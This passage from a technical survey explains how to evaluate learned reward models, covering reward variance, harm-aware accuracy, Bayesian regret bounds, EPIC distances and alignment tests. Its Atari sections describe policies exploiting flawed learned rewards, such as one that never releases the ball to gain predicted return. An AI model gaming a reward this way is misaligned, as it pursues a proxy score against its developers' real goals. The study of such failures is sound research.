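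The effect is easiest to see in a simplified policy that gives each whole answer y its own adjustable number, called a *logit*. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its logit, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all answers. Shang and colleagues show that if training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the logit changes at the rate

d logit(y)/dt = π(y) · (R̂(y) − R̄),

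where π(y) is the current probability of the answer and R̄ is the current mean learned reward. The term in brackets is the answer's advantage. An answer gains ground quickly only if it is both likely and clearly better than average.

Suppose a policy gives a good answer and a mediocre one with equal probability, and almost never gives a terrible one. One reward model scores the three answers 1, 0 and −1, and another scores them 1, 0.98 and −1. Both have perfect accuracy. But the gap between the two likely answers is 50 times smaller under the second model, so the policy takes 50 times as long to learn to prefer the good answer. Rescaling the scores to a common range would not help, because the good and terrible answers already give both models the same range.

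Razin and colleagues describe this with *reward variance*, the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two independent answers. Here it is 0.25 for the first reward model and 0.0001 for the second. They prove that the time needed to raise the mean reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

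with the variance measured before training and averaged over the training prompts. The result holds for the true reward as well as the learned one, and for ordinary language models that write one token at a time. In the example, the variance is 2,500 times smaller, so this minimum time is about 14 times longer. The actual slowdown is 50-fold, which is consistent with a lower bound.

Accuracy does not limit variance. For the simplified policy, Razin and colleagues prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others, as does the reward with an accuracy of 0.2% over 1,000 outputs. Training time is then inversely proportional to that answer's initial probability.

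### Equally accurate rewards at different speeds

To test this on real language models, Razin and colleagues used a public reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward. They trained five reward models on preferences labelled by ArmoRM. The five differed in the share of prompts, from 0% to 100%, for which the answers came from the policy itself rather than the UltraFeedback dataset. The researchers also made a version of ArmoRM that keeps its ranking of answers but narrows the gaps between their rewards. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they used each one to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

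| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% policy answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% policy answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% policy answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% policy answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
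| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned rewards even raised the true reward more than ArmoRM did, although ArmoRM was the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on dataset answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

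These rank correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they come from only six rewards. One of the six is the compressed ArmoRM, which the researchers built to have high accuracy and low variance. Variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the five learned reward models in the same order, so those five alone can't show which of the two matters. The experiment does show that a perfectly accurate reward can be a poor choice for a short training run, but it provides much less evidence about how often low variance is the problem with ordinary reward models.

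The advantage of a high-variance reward can also disappear with longer training. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. More accurate rewards usually reached a given level of true reward with less change to the policy, measured by KL divergence. Accuracy therefore matters more as a developer optimises the policy more strongly.

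Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model can suit one policy but not another. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ran from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that gave the largest gain in true reward differed between language models, which a leaderboard with a single score per reward model can't show. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in learned reward, but because of its errors it didn't produce the largest gains in true reward.

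### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Variance describes a reward model as a whole. Shang and colleagues use the logit equation to study how individual mistakes affect training, and sort those mistakes by their effect on the true reward.

Mistakes in how far a bad answer's learned reward falls below the mean are usually *benign*. If an answer's learned reward starts below the mean, its advantage is negative and stays negative, because the mean learned reward never falls during exact gradient training. The answer's logit therefore goes down whether its learned reward is slightly or far below the mean. The exception is the best answer, which the policy will fail to learn if its learned reward starts below the mean. Mistakes about very unlikely answers are also benign for a limited training time.

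Scoring a bad answer above the best one is the familiar harmful mistake, but a middling score can also do harm if the language model is already likely to produce the bad answer. Training can then make that answer more likely and delay the discovery of the best one.

A mistake can even be *beneficial* when the true reward has a trap of this kind. Take three answers with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the values that Shang and colleagues use in their own simulations. Suppose the policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 90% and the bad one 9%. The mean true reward is 0.01 + 0.72 − 0.09 = 0.64. If training uses the true reward, the logits of the best and the mediocre answer grow at the rates

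best: 0.01 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.0036

mediocre: 0.90 × (0.8 − 0.64) = 0.144.

The mediocre answer has a smaller advantage than the best answer, but it gains 40 times as fast because it is 90 times as likely, so the probability of the best answer falls. As the policy concentrates on the mediocre answer, the mean reward approaches 0.8, the mediocre answer's advantage shrinks towards zero, and training almost stops.

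Now suppose the learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The mean learned reward is then −0.98, and the rates are

best: 0.01 × (1 + 0.98) = 0.0198

mediocre: 0.90 × (−1 + 0.98) = −0.018.

The best answer becomes more likely from the start. The table shows the mean true reward over time in both cases, computed by solving the logit equation numerically.

| Training time | Trained on the true reward | Trained with the mediocre answer scored −1 |
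|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

With the wrong reward, the best answer reaches a probability of one half after about 31 units of time. With the true reward, its probability first falls to about 0.1%, and it takes roughly 6,000 units to reach one half. Shang and colleagues prove that we can make this difference in time as large as we like by making the best answer less likely at the start.

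The table also shows that the wrong reward makes the policy worse for a while than it was at the start. Training first moves probability away from the mediocre answer, and some of it goes to the bad one. A developer who stopped at 20 units would conclude that the error was harmful. If the policy could never produce the best answer, the error would have no benefit to offset this loss.

Initial reward variance is misleading here. It is 0.27 under the true reward and only 0.04 under the wrong one, yet training with the wrong reward is much faster in the end. Shang and colleagues note that the trouble with the true reward is a collapse in variance during training, as nearly all the policy's answers become the same mediocre one. Measuring the variance before training can't reveal this.

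### From one prompt to a language model

The proofs rest on three main simplifications. There is only one prompt, training follows exact gradients instead of estimates from samples, and the policy is a *linear softmax* policy. In such a policy, each answer has a fixed list of features, and its logit is a weighted sum of them. The logit equation above is the special case in which the answers' features are of unit length and have nothing in common. In general, raising one answer's logit also changes the others:

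d logit(y)/dt = Σ π(z) · (R̂(z) − R̄) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the sum runs over all answers z, including y, and ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is the inner product of their features, which measures how similar they are.

Similarity between the answers can reverse this conclusion. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, as a correct proof with a small gap resembles a complete proof, then learning the mediocre answer also raises the probability of the best one. When the two are very similar, the policy may find the best answer only if the mediocre one gets a middling reward. If their features oppose each other, the policy gets stuck more firmly on the mediocre answer and may never leave it. To tell which case applies, an evaluator would have to know how a real language model generalises between the two answers, which a list of rewards doesn't show.

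Shang and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. They compared a reward that gave half a point for each instruction followed with one that gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with half points, but could learn both with the stricter reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where the model learned both instructions quickly with half points but failed to with the stricter reward.

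### Harm-aware accuracy

These results suggest a correction to ranking accuracy. Shang and colleagues' *harm-aware accuracy* counts a comparison as correct if every rejected answer scores below the preferred answer, as usual, or if every rejected answer scores below the policy's mean learned reward. In the second case, the policy is unlikely to learn any of the rejected answers, so the wrong order may not matter. Estimating the mean requires sampling answers from the policy, which takes little compute compared with training the policy.

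Suppose the policy's answers to a prompt have a mean score of 2. A reward model that scores the preferred answer 0 and the rejected one 1 gets no penalty, because both scores are below the mean. A reward model that scores them 3 and 4 is penalised, because training would favour the rejected answer. Ordinary accuracy counts both rankings as mistakes.

The correction can exclude too many errors. In the first of these cases, training will also lower the probability of the preferred answer. If that is the best answer the policy could give, the reward model has made a serious mistake that harm-aware accuracy doesn't count. A reward model that scored every answer in the test set below the policy's mean would get perfect harm-aware accuracy. The evaluator can't detect such cases from the labels, because they only record which of two answers is better, not whether either is good.

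To test the correction in practice, Shang and colleagues trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on each of 13 reward models. ArmoRM again stood in for the true reward. Compared with ordinary accuracy, harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in true reward, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually lost less of the achievable gain. Giving less weight to unlikely answers, which the theory also recommends, did not consistently help.

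Even so, the correlations in the main experiment stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. They were much weaker than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found with PPO, probably in part because these 13 reward models differed in far more than label noise. Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on the prompts used to train the policies, which should have made prediction easier. When they used RewardBench 2 instead, accuracy predicted the results much less well.

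Part of the problem may lie in the labels, because rankings contain no information about the gaps between the true rewards. These gaps affect how fast a policy learns and how much true reward each mistake loses, and reweighting the comparisons cannot recover them.

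## Evaluation methods that do not need the true reward

Ranking accuracy can be measured from people's choices alone, but it is a poor guide to how much true reward a policy will lose. To assess that loss more directly, an evaluator can work with a set of rewards that might be true, compare separately learned rewards, ask a person a few well-chosen questions, or examine the learned reward itself. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the true reward, and if that assumption is wrong, a bad reward can be judged good.

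### A pessimistic return from many possible rewards

Many rewards usually fit the same demonstrations and choices, so a learner can keep a set of rewards instead of picking one. Bayesian methods start from a *prior*, a probability distribution over rewards, and update it to a *posterior* by raising the probability of rewards that make the data likely. To judge a policy, the evaluator draws rewards from the posterior, computes the policy's return under each, and reports a low quantile, such as the return that the policy exceeds under 95% of the rewards.

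Suppose the neighbour unlocks a gate, so the garden robot can now reach the door in one step via the neighbour's drive. The owner has never gone that way, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about whether the owner would mind. The table shows the return of each route under five equally likely candidate rewards. All five assign 10 to a parcel and fit the owner's habit of taking the path instead of crossing the flower bed.

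| Candidate reward | Path | Neighbour's drive | Flower bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | −10 |
| Mean | 9 | 9.2 | 2 |
| Lowest | 9 | 6 | −10 |

The drive has the highest mean return. With only five candidates, the 5% quantile is the lowest return, which is 9 for the path and 6 for the drive. A cautious evaluator would therefore choose the path and accept a mean return 0.2 lower than the drive's.

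Regret works the same way, except that the pessimistic value is a high quantile. The path has a regret of 1 under the first four candidates, where the drive is better, and 0 under the fifth. The drive has a regret of 0 under the first four and 3 under the fifth. The pessimistic regret is therefore 1 for the path and 3 for the drive.

These bounds depend on how much the candidates disagree, so they fail if all the candidates share an error. Suppose the candidates come from comparisons between doorbell-camera videos, which don't show the flower bed. None of the five then includes a penalty for ruined flowers, so crossing the flower bed has a return of 10 under every candidate. The pessimistic return is therefore also 10, although the true return is 4. Drawing 100,000 rewards instead of five would not help, because the labels contain no evidence of the penalty and the learner's set of possible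 rewards doesn't include it.

### Regret bounds on grids and a simulated road

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the regret version for demonstrations. They draw rewards by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. The scale of the reward is arbitrary, so they make the absolute values of the feature weights add up to 1. For each sampled reward, they find the best policy and compute how much worse the tested policy does than the best one.

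They also allow for the limited number of samples. With N regrets sorted from lowest to highest, their bound on the α quantile is the regret in position

k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, they report the 961st regret instead of the 950th. The formula assumes independent samples, but successive steps of a random walk resemble each other, so the real confidence is lower unless the walk is long. In any case, the 95% covers only sampling error, not the chance that the candidates share a mistake.

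Brown and Niekum tested the bounds on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight kinds of terrain. For policies from an older learning algorithm, the average bound on the 95% quantile was 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. The true regret was below the bound in 98% of trials. An earlier theoretical guarantee for the same algorithm gave bounds of 143, 64 and 48, which are uninformative because no policy on these grids can lose more than 10. The earlier guarantee would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

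The comparison favours the newer method, because the researchers drew the true rewards at random from the same range that the prior covered evenly. The newer method needs a prior, which the earlier guarantee doesn't, and an assumption about how reliable the demonstrator is. When demonstrators acted at random 20% of the time, assuming moderate reliability gave accurate bounds, but assuming nearly perfect demonstrations often gave bounds below the true regret. Skalse showed that misjudging the demonstrator's randomness only changes the scale of the learned reward if data is unlimited. When there is little data, the same mistake can also make the posterior too narrow.

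In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum used one demonstration of 100 steps to rank three policies. The demonstrator changed lanes at random but avoided collisions and stayed on the road. Brown and Niekum compared their bound with a worst-case bound, which is calculated by comparing how often each feature occurs in the demonstration and under the policy, then putting all the weight on the feature with the largest difference.

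| Policy | Collisions | Posterior regret bound | Worst-case regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The posterior bound ranks the policies correctly, but the worst-case bound puts the safe driver last. The safe driver spends much more time in the right lane than the demonstrator, and this difference is larger than the difference in collisions. The posterior gives little probability to a reward that depends only on the lane, because the demonstrator kept steering around cars.

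### Return bounds in Atari games

Finding the best policy for every sampled reward is impractical in a video game, where training one policy takes more than ten hours. Brown and Niekum (2019) avoid this in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* by learning from ranked demonstrations. They ranked 12 mediocre games by true score and used the Bradley–Terry model to calculate how likely each candidate reward made that ranking. This calculation doesn't require a trained policy.

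A neural network first learns 65 features of the screen from the same rankings. The researchers then freeze the features and vary only their weights. A policy's return is the weighted sum of its feature totals, so one run of the policy is enough to calculate its return under every sampled reward. Drawing 100,000 rewards took about five minutes on a laptop.

Brown and Niekum tested the bounds on seven policies for Breakout, a game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Policies A to D come from successive stages of training on the true score. Two more were trained on learned rewards, one on the posterior mean reward and the other on the most probable reward. The seventh policy never releases the ball.

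| Breakout policy | Mean predicted return | 5% quantile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −1.7 | 2.2 |
| B | 7.4 | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| C | 12.4 | 7.5 | 26.7 |
| D | 21.5 | 11.6 | 43.8 |
| Trained on the mean reward | 88.1 | 25.2 | 392.5 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 2,030.4 | 75.7 | 419.7 |
| Never releases the ball | 6,256.2 | −134.9 | 0 |

The 5% quantile ranks all seven policies correctly, but the mean puts the idle policy first. Brown and Niekum suspected that the learned reward gave a small positive amount at each step, which would favour long games. An idle game lasts almost 100,000 steps, until the emulator stops it. Some of the sampled rewards penalised idling heavily, which lowered the idle policy's 5% quantile.

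The same method failed in Beam Rider, a shooting game. The policy trained on the mean reward had a higher 5% quantile than policy D (61.2 against 9.6) but a much lower true score (879 against 2,619). Almost all the sampled rewards must therefore have shared the error that this policy exploited. Training on the average of the samples probably encourages this, because it favours behaviour that most of them reward, even when they are wrong.

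In Enduro, a racing game, the quantile instead underrated the best policy. That policy had a true score of 570 but the lowest quantile, below that of a policy with a true score of 8. Brown and Niekum report that the bounds were less useful for ranking policies in some games, and suggest that the features may have overfitted to the rankings.

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) therefore also trained the features on other tasks, such as predicting the next frame or the player's action. In Beam Rider, an idle policy now had the highest mean return, 102.5, but a 5% quantile of −1,557. The researchers also recorded people playing Beam Rider well, badly, suicidally, and in a way that looked normal but avoided hitting enemies. Ranking these four games by the quantile gave the same order as their true scores. The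 main Beam Rider comparison does not include a policy trained on the learned reward, the case that had gone wrong before.

Breakout now had the opposite problem. A policy with a true score of 401 had a quantile of −370, while the policy that never released the ball had a quantile of 1, slightly above that of a weak policy that did play the game. Brown and colleagues explain that the best demonstration scored only 32, so the learner had never seen the ball hit the upper bricks and could not rule out that hitting them was bad. A low quantile can therefore mean either that a policy is bad or that it reaches situations missing from the demonstrations.

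The remedy was to rank one game from each of the two policies against the original 12. The good policy's quantile then rose to 289, and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. This required only two more games, but someone had to rank them correctly.

### Uncertainty about the reward and about the policy

An evaluator who finds the bound too loose can ask for more demonstrations. Which ones are most useful depends on whether the aim is to know the reward or to get a good policy. In the original garden, the penalty for the flowers could be 2 or 2,000. That leaves the reward very uncertain, but the robot should take the path either way. Whether the owner minds the neighbour's drive matters more for the policy, because it can change the best route.

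Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat learning the reward and learning a policy as separate objectives. They try to make the posterior over the reward as narrow as possible, and they want the policy's regret to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The policy objective is the earlier quantile bound in another form, since it requires the 1 − δ quantile of regret to be no higher than ε.

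They give an example in which an older method requests a demonstration in the wrong state. In one state, the first action is worth either 5 or 7 and the second is worth 1, so the first is certainly better. In another state, each action is worth 2 with probability 0.1 and 3 otherwise, so either might be better. The older method requests a demonstration where it is least certain how often the expert takes each action. That is the first state, because a noisy expert would choose the better action slightly more often if it were worth 7 instead of 5. A demonstration there would improve the estimate of the reward but could not improve the policy.

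Another method selects states where the expert's next action is hard to predict. In one of Bajgar and colleagues' grids, it kept selecting a "jail" that the agent could never leave. All actions there were equally good, so the expert chose at random and the demonstrations contained no useful information.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the regret bounds directly and comes closer to the second objective. It selects queries to reduce a high quantile of the policy's regret. Bajgar and colleagues point out that the regret from a starting state may come from a mistake much later in the trajectory, where a demonstration would be more useful.

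Their own method asks for demonstrations that are likely to reveal whether the policy's action in each state is correct, nearly correct or wrong. A variant gives more weight to the states that the policy visits often. On 10 × 10 grids with two possible starting states, the weighted variant reached zero true regret within 50 queries and did much better than a method designed to learn the reward. The unweighted version did about as well as that method, so the advantage depended on the weighting, not just on targeting regret. On 8 × 8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, methods designed to learn the reward and methods that target regret did about equally well on both objectives.

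Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected number of queries. For 100 states, four actions, a discount of 0.9, ε = δ = 0.1 and a fairly reliable expert, the limit is more than a trillion, so it guarantees that the process eventually finishes but is useless for planning. The theory and the experiments assume that the learner knows exactly how noisy the expert is. An evaluator who misjudges the noise may stop querying too soon.

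### Agreement between learned rewards

The candidates in a posterior usually come from one learner and one dataset. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards from different learners or datasets with a distance such as EPIC, which ignores scale and shaping, and grouping those that are close together. They argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct because several methods reached a similar result.

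Their maze results partially check this idea. Over the mixture of random and expert transitions, the rewards learned from numerical labels and from comparisons were 0.026 and 0.057 from the true reward, so by the triangle inequality they were at most 0.083 from each other. The two adversarial rewards, at 0.40 and 0.89 from the true reward, were at least 0.49 apart and at least 0.34 from either good reward. The two good rewards were therefore the only close pair, and an evaluator could have found them without the true reward.

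But a different choice of transitions could have undermined this result. On transitions from random actions, Mirage, the reward with one badly overvalued spot, was only 0.017 from the true reward. It would have joined the good cluster, at most 0.053 from one member and 0.086 from the other.

The maze is also an easy case because the researchers generated all the training data from the true reward. The errors in the bad rewards came from their learning algorithms, which can easily fail in different ways. A mistake in the data is more likely to affect every reward trained on it.

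Suppose each set of labels has an independent 30% chance of missing the flowers, and each learner reproduces its labels faithfully. If five learners use five separate sets, there is only a 16% chance that most of them miss the flowers. If all five use the same set, they always agree, and there is a 30% chance that they are all wrong. Suppose instead that four learners share one set and the fifth has its own. When the two sets disagree about the flowers, the four learners form the larger cluster, but they are right only half the time, because there are two independent pieces of evidence and the cluster's size depends only on how many learners used each one.

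An evaluator should therefore count independent sources of data rather than reward models. Even this count can overstate the amount of independent evidence, because separate groups of labellers may share a habit, such as favouring long answers. Many reward models also start from the same language model and may inherit its mistakes.

Disagreement between learned rewards is more reliable evidence than agreement. If two rewards lead to different optimal behaviour, at least one must be wrong for someone with a single best policy. Even rewards learned from shared data can disagree in useful ways where the data are sparse. McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks trained on the same data, and this still removed the worst failures on the grid, probably because the networks made different mistakes in states they had rarely seen.

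### Comparison with a proxy

When the true reward takes a lot of resources to query, Gleave and colleagues compare the learned reward with a proxy that is within ε of the true reward. If the learned reward is at distance d from the proxy, then by the triangle inequality its distance from the true reward is between d − ε and d + ε.

Suppose the proxy is at most ε = 0.05 from the true reward. A learned reward at a distance of 0.30 from the proxy is then between 0.25 and 0.35 from the true reward, so the evaluator can reject it in favour of one at 0.02 from the proxy, which is at most 0.07 from the true reward. But the evaluator can't tell whether a reward at 0.02 from the proxy is better than one at 0.06, because the first could be anywhere from 0 to 0.07 from the true reward and the second anywhere from 0.01 to 0.11.

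An ε of 0.05 is also hard to achieve, because under the EPIC formula it requires a correlation of 0.995 between the standardised proxy and the standardised true reward. At a correlation of 0.9, ε is 0.22. A learned reward identical to the true reward would then be measured as 0.22 away from it. The same error could hide a real difference, since a learned reward that matched the proxy exactly would be 0.22 from the true reward.

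If nobody can query the true reward, the evaluator can still train a proxy on a large amount of human data, as Gleave and colleagues suggest for benchmarks, but then ε is unknown. More data reduces the proxy's random error but not mistakes that most labellers share, and comparing the proxy with held-out labels from the same people doesn't reveal those mistakes. The gold reward models in studies of overoptimisation have the same limitation.

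Careful measurement can also miss a fault in the proxy if the measurements cover the wrong transitions. Someone who built Mirage as a proxy and checked it only on random actions would find an ε of 0.017. A learned reward with the same overvalued spot would then have a distance of zero from the proxy and seem almost perfect.

### A driving test for learned rewards

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) propose a way to test whether a robot will behave acceptably without learning everything about its reward. They call a robot exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward is also optimal under the person's reward. They aim to check this with as few questions as possible.

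The simplest version assumes that both rewards are weighted sums of the same features. For each state, the tester takes the best action under the person's reward and one of the worse actions, and computes the discounted feature totals that follow from each. If w′ is the learned weight vector and Φ the vector of feature totals, the robot passes if

w′ · (Φ(best action) − Φ(worse action)) > 0

for every such pair. The tester then drops every condition that follows from the others, and the rest make up the test.

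In the original garden, let the features be a delivered parcel and crossed flowers. With γ = 0.9, the path has totals of (0.9, 0) and the flower bed (1, 1), so the test has a single condition:

−0.1 × (parcel weight) − (flower weight) > 0.

If the parcel weight is 10, the flower weight must be below −1. Learned weights of −2 and −2,000 both pass, though their L2 errors would be very different. A weight of 0 fails. The condition also excludes a reward of zero everywhere, because the path and the flower bed are both optimal under that reward and the robot might choose either.

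The tester can ask, without reading the weights, which of two trajectories has the higher return under the learned reward. In one of Brown and colleagues' grids, the agent gets 50 for reaching a goal, −1 for each step on land and −50 for each step in water. Two questions are enough here, one to check that the agent would rather reach the goal than cross more land, and one to check that it would rather cross land than water.

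In these examples the tester knows the true reward, and the test only saves effort. When the person can't write the reward down, Brown and colleagues collect the person's choices between pairs of trajectories and use some of those choices as the test. They estimate the difference in value between the trajectories in each pair and leave out pairs that are nearly tied. The robot passes if it makes the same choice as the person on every remaining pair.

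They tried this in a driving simulator with a synthetic person, whose hidden reward let them check the results. The best tests correctly classified every reward as aligned or not, and one of them used just six of 100 choices. Collecting more than 50 choices helped little. In a pilot study with real people's choices, the resulting test was 72% accurate. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tested rewards were aligned. If half were, guessing would give 50%, but if 70% were, a test that passed every reward would be almost as accurate.

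The method depends heavily on the assumption about shared features. Suppose the learned reward also contains a large penalty for driving over a garden hose, and the tester's list of features doesn't include hoses. The robot passes the test while the hose is in the shed, but when somebody leaves it on the path, the robot drives over the flowers to avoid it. Brown and colleagues reply that the features can be complex and learned, that robots can sometimes detect when their features don't explain a person's input, and that an approximate match may be good enough. The pilot study weakly supports the last point, because the people judged what they saw on a screen, not a list of features.

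Tests that observe only the robot's actions need a further assumption. Even a correct action in every state proves little about a robot that acts partly at random, because it might act differently next time. For their exact results, Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the robot always takes an action that is optimal for its reward, although trained policies often don't, as earlier sections showed.

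They also prove that two specially built environments are enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward. The tester must be able to build any environment, know the true reward and see the robot's whole optimal policy in both test environments. Passing a test after an ordinary change, such as adding wind, still can't guarantee passing the next one, because such a change isn't designed to expose every difference between the rewards.

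### Rankings of whole trajectories

An evaluator can also have a person rank several trajectories, then compare that ranking with the ranking by learned return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes a measure of this kind. The two rankings can again be compared with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Without ties, τ is twice the ranking accuracy minus 1, so it has the same weakness of counting all mistakes equally.

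Asking the person to rank chance outcomes can reveal errors in the size of the rewards that a ranking of the routes alone cannot show. The learned reward that overvalued the lawn at 8 ranked the three garden routes correctly, so its τ is 1, but it misplaced a coin toss between the path and the flower bed. If the person also ranks that coin toss, the learned reward puts one of the six pairs in the wrong order, and τ falls to 0.67.

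Some harmless differences between reward functions do not affect the measure, even without canonicalisation. Multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes the ranking of trajectories, and neither does potential shaping if all the trajectories start in the same state and run until the episode ends.

The choice of trajectories matters as much as the person's judgement. Suppose 99 of 100 recorded deliveries use the path and one crosses the flower bed. A random sample of ten would miss the crossing 90% of the time, leaving the evaluator with no information about the flowers. Comparing one delivery of each kind would be a better test, because it would show that the person and the learned reward rank the two routes in opposite orders. But the evaluator has to think of crossing the flower bed or find a policy that does it. The person also has to see the damage, which would not be visible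 on the doorbell camera.

### Inspecting the reward itself

All these comparisons use only the numbers that the learned reward outputs. Sometimes an evaluator can also inspect how the reward computes them. If a language model wrote the reward as a short program, anyone who can read code can check whether it mentions the flowers. If the reward is a weighted sum of named features, an evaluator can spot obvious faults such as a positive weight on collisions.

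People overlook faults even in rewards they wrote themselves, and a checklist can help catch them. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) describes earlier research that found major flaws in hand-designed rewards for autonomous driving and proposed eight sanity checks for such rewards.

A neural network is harder to interpret. The 64 screen features that Brown and colleagues used for Atari have no names, so their weights mean little to a person. Michaud and colleagues therefore studied methods for interpreting learned rewards. One simple method is to change the input and see how the reward changes. For example, the evaluator might edit a camera image so that wheel tracks run through the flower bed. If the reward stays the same, it doesn't account for the damage. This test doesn't require the true reward, only the knowledge that damaged flowers should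 lower the reward. But if the network processes the edited image differently from a real one, the reward may change because of the editing rather than the damage.

Potential shaping can make a perfectly good reward look wrong. In the earlier example of the hall and the kitchen, staying in the kitchen is the only move with a true reward, but shaping lowers its reward to 0. An inspector might conclude that staying in the kitchen has no value. The canonical form of the same reward is easier to read:

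| Move | Shaped reward | Canonical reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0.725 |
| Enter the kitchen | 9 | 0.225 |
| Stay in the hall | 0 | −0.225 |
| Leave the kitchen | −10 | −0.725 |

Canonicalising a reward before inspecting it would therefore make sense, at least in tasks with many steps. A reward model that scores one answer per prompt needs only a correction for its average score on that prompt.

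Reward models that write out their reasoning seem easier to inspect, and Lai and colleagues found unsound written reasons for many correct verdicts. The written reasons may not be what determined the verdict, but an evaluator can test them by changing the answer. For example, if the stated reason for preferring an answer is that it is comforting, removing its bullet points should not reverse the verdict.

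Gleave and colleagues suggest combining inspection with clustering. If inspection showed that one reward was close to the true reward, the triangle inequality would limit the error of every other reward in its cluster, and the EPIC bound would then limit their regret. Inspection rarely measures that distance, though. It can show that a reward responds to flowers and ignores bullet points, but measuring the distance would require knowing how the reward behaves on all other inputs. A fault found by inspection is good evidence against a reward, but an evaluator who finds none may have looked in the wrong place.

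| Method | What replaces the true reward | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior return or regret bound | A set of candidates that includes a reward close to the true one, and a correct model of the people who supplied the data | All the candidates share an error |
| Agreement between learned rewards | Independent mistakes | The rewards share data, labellers or a base model |
| Distance from a proxy | A proxy with a known, small error | The proxy's error is unknown, or its faults lie outside the tested transitions |
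| Alignment test | Correct answers from a person, and features shared by the person and the robot | The learned reward depends on something the test leaves out |
| Ranking of trajectories | A person's ranking of a well-chosen set | The set leaves out the harmful behaviour, or the person can't see the harm |
| Inspection | The evaluator's knowledge of what should affect the reward | The evaluator doesn't think of the fault, or misreads a harmless difference |
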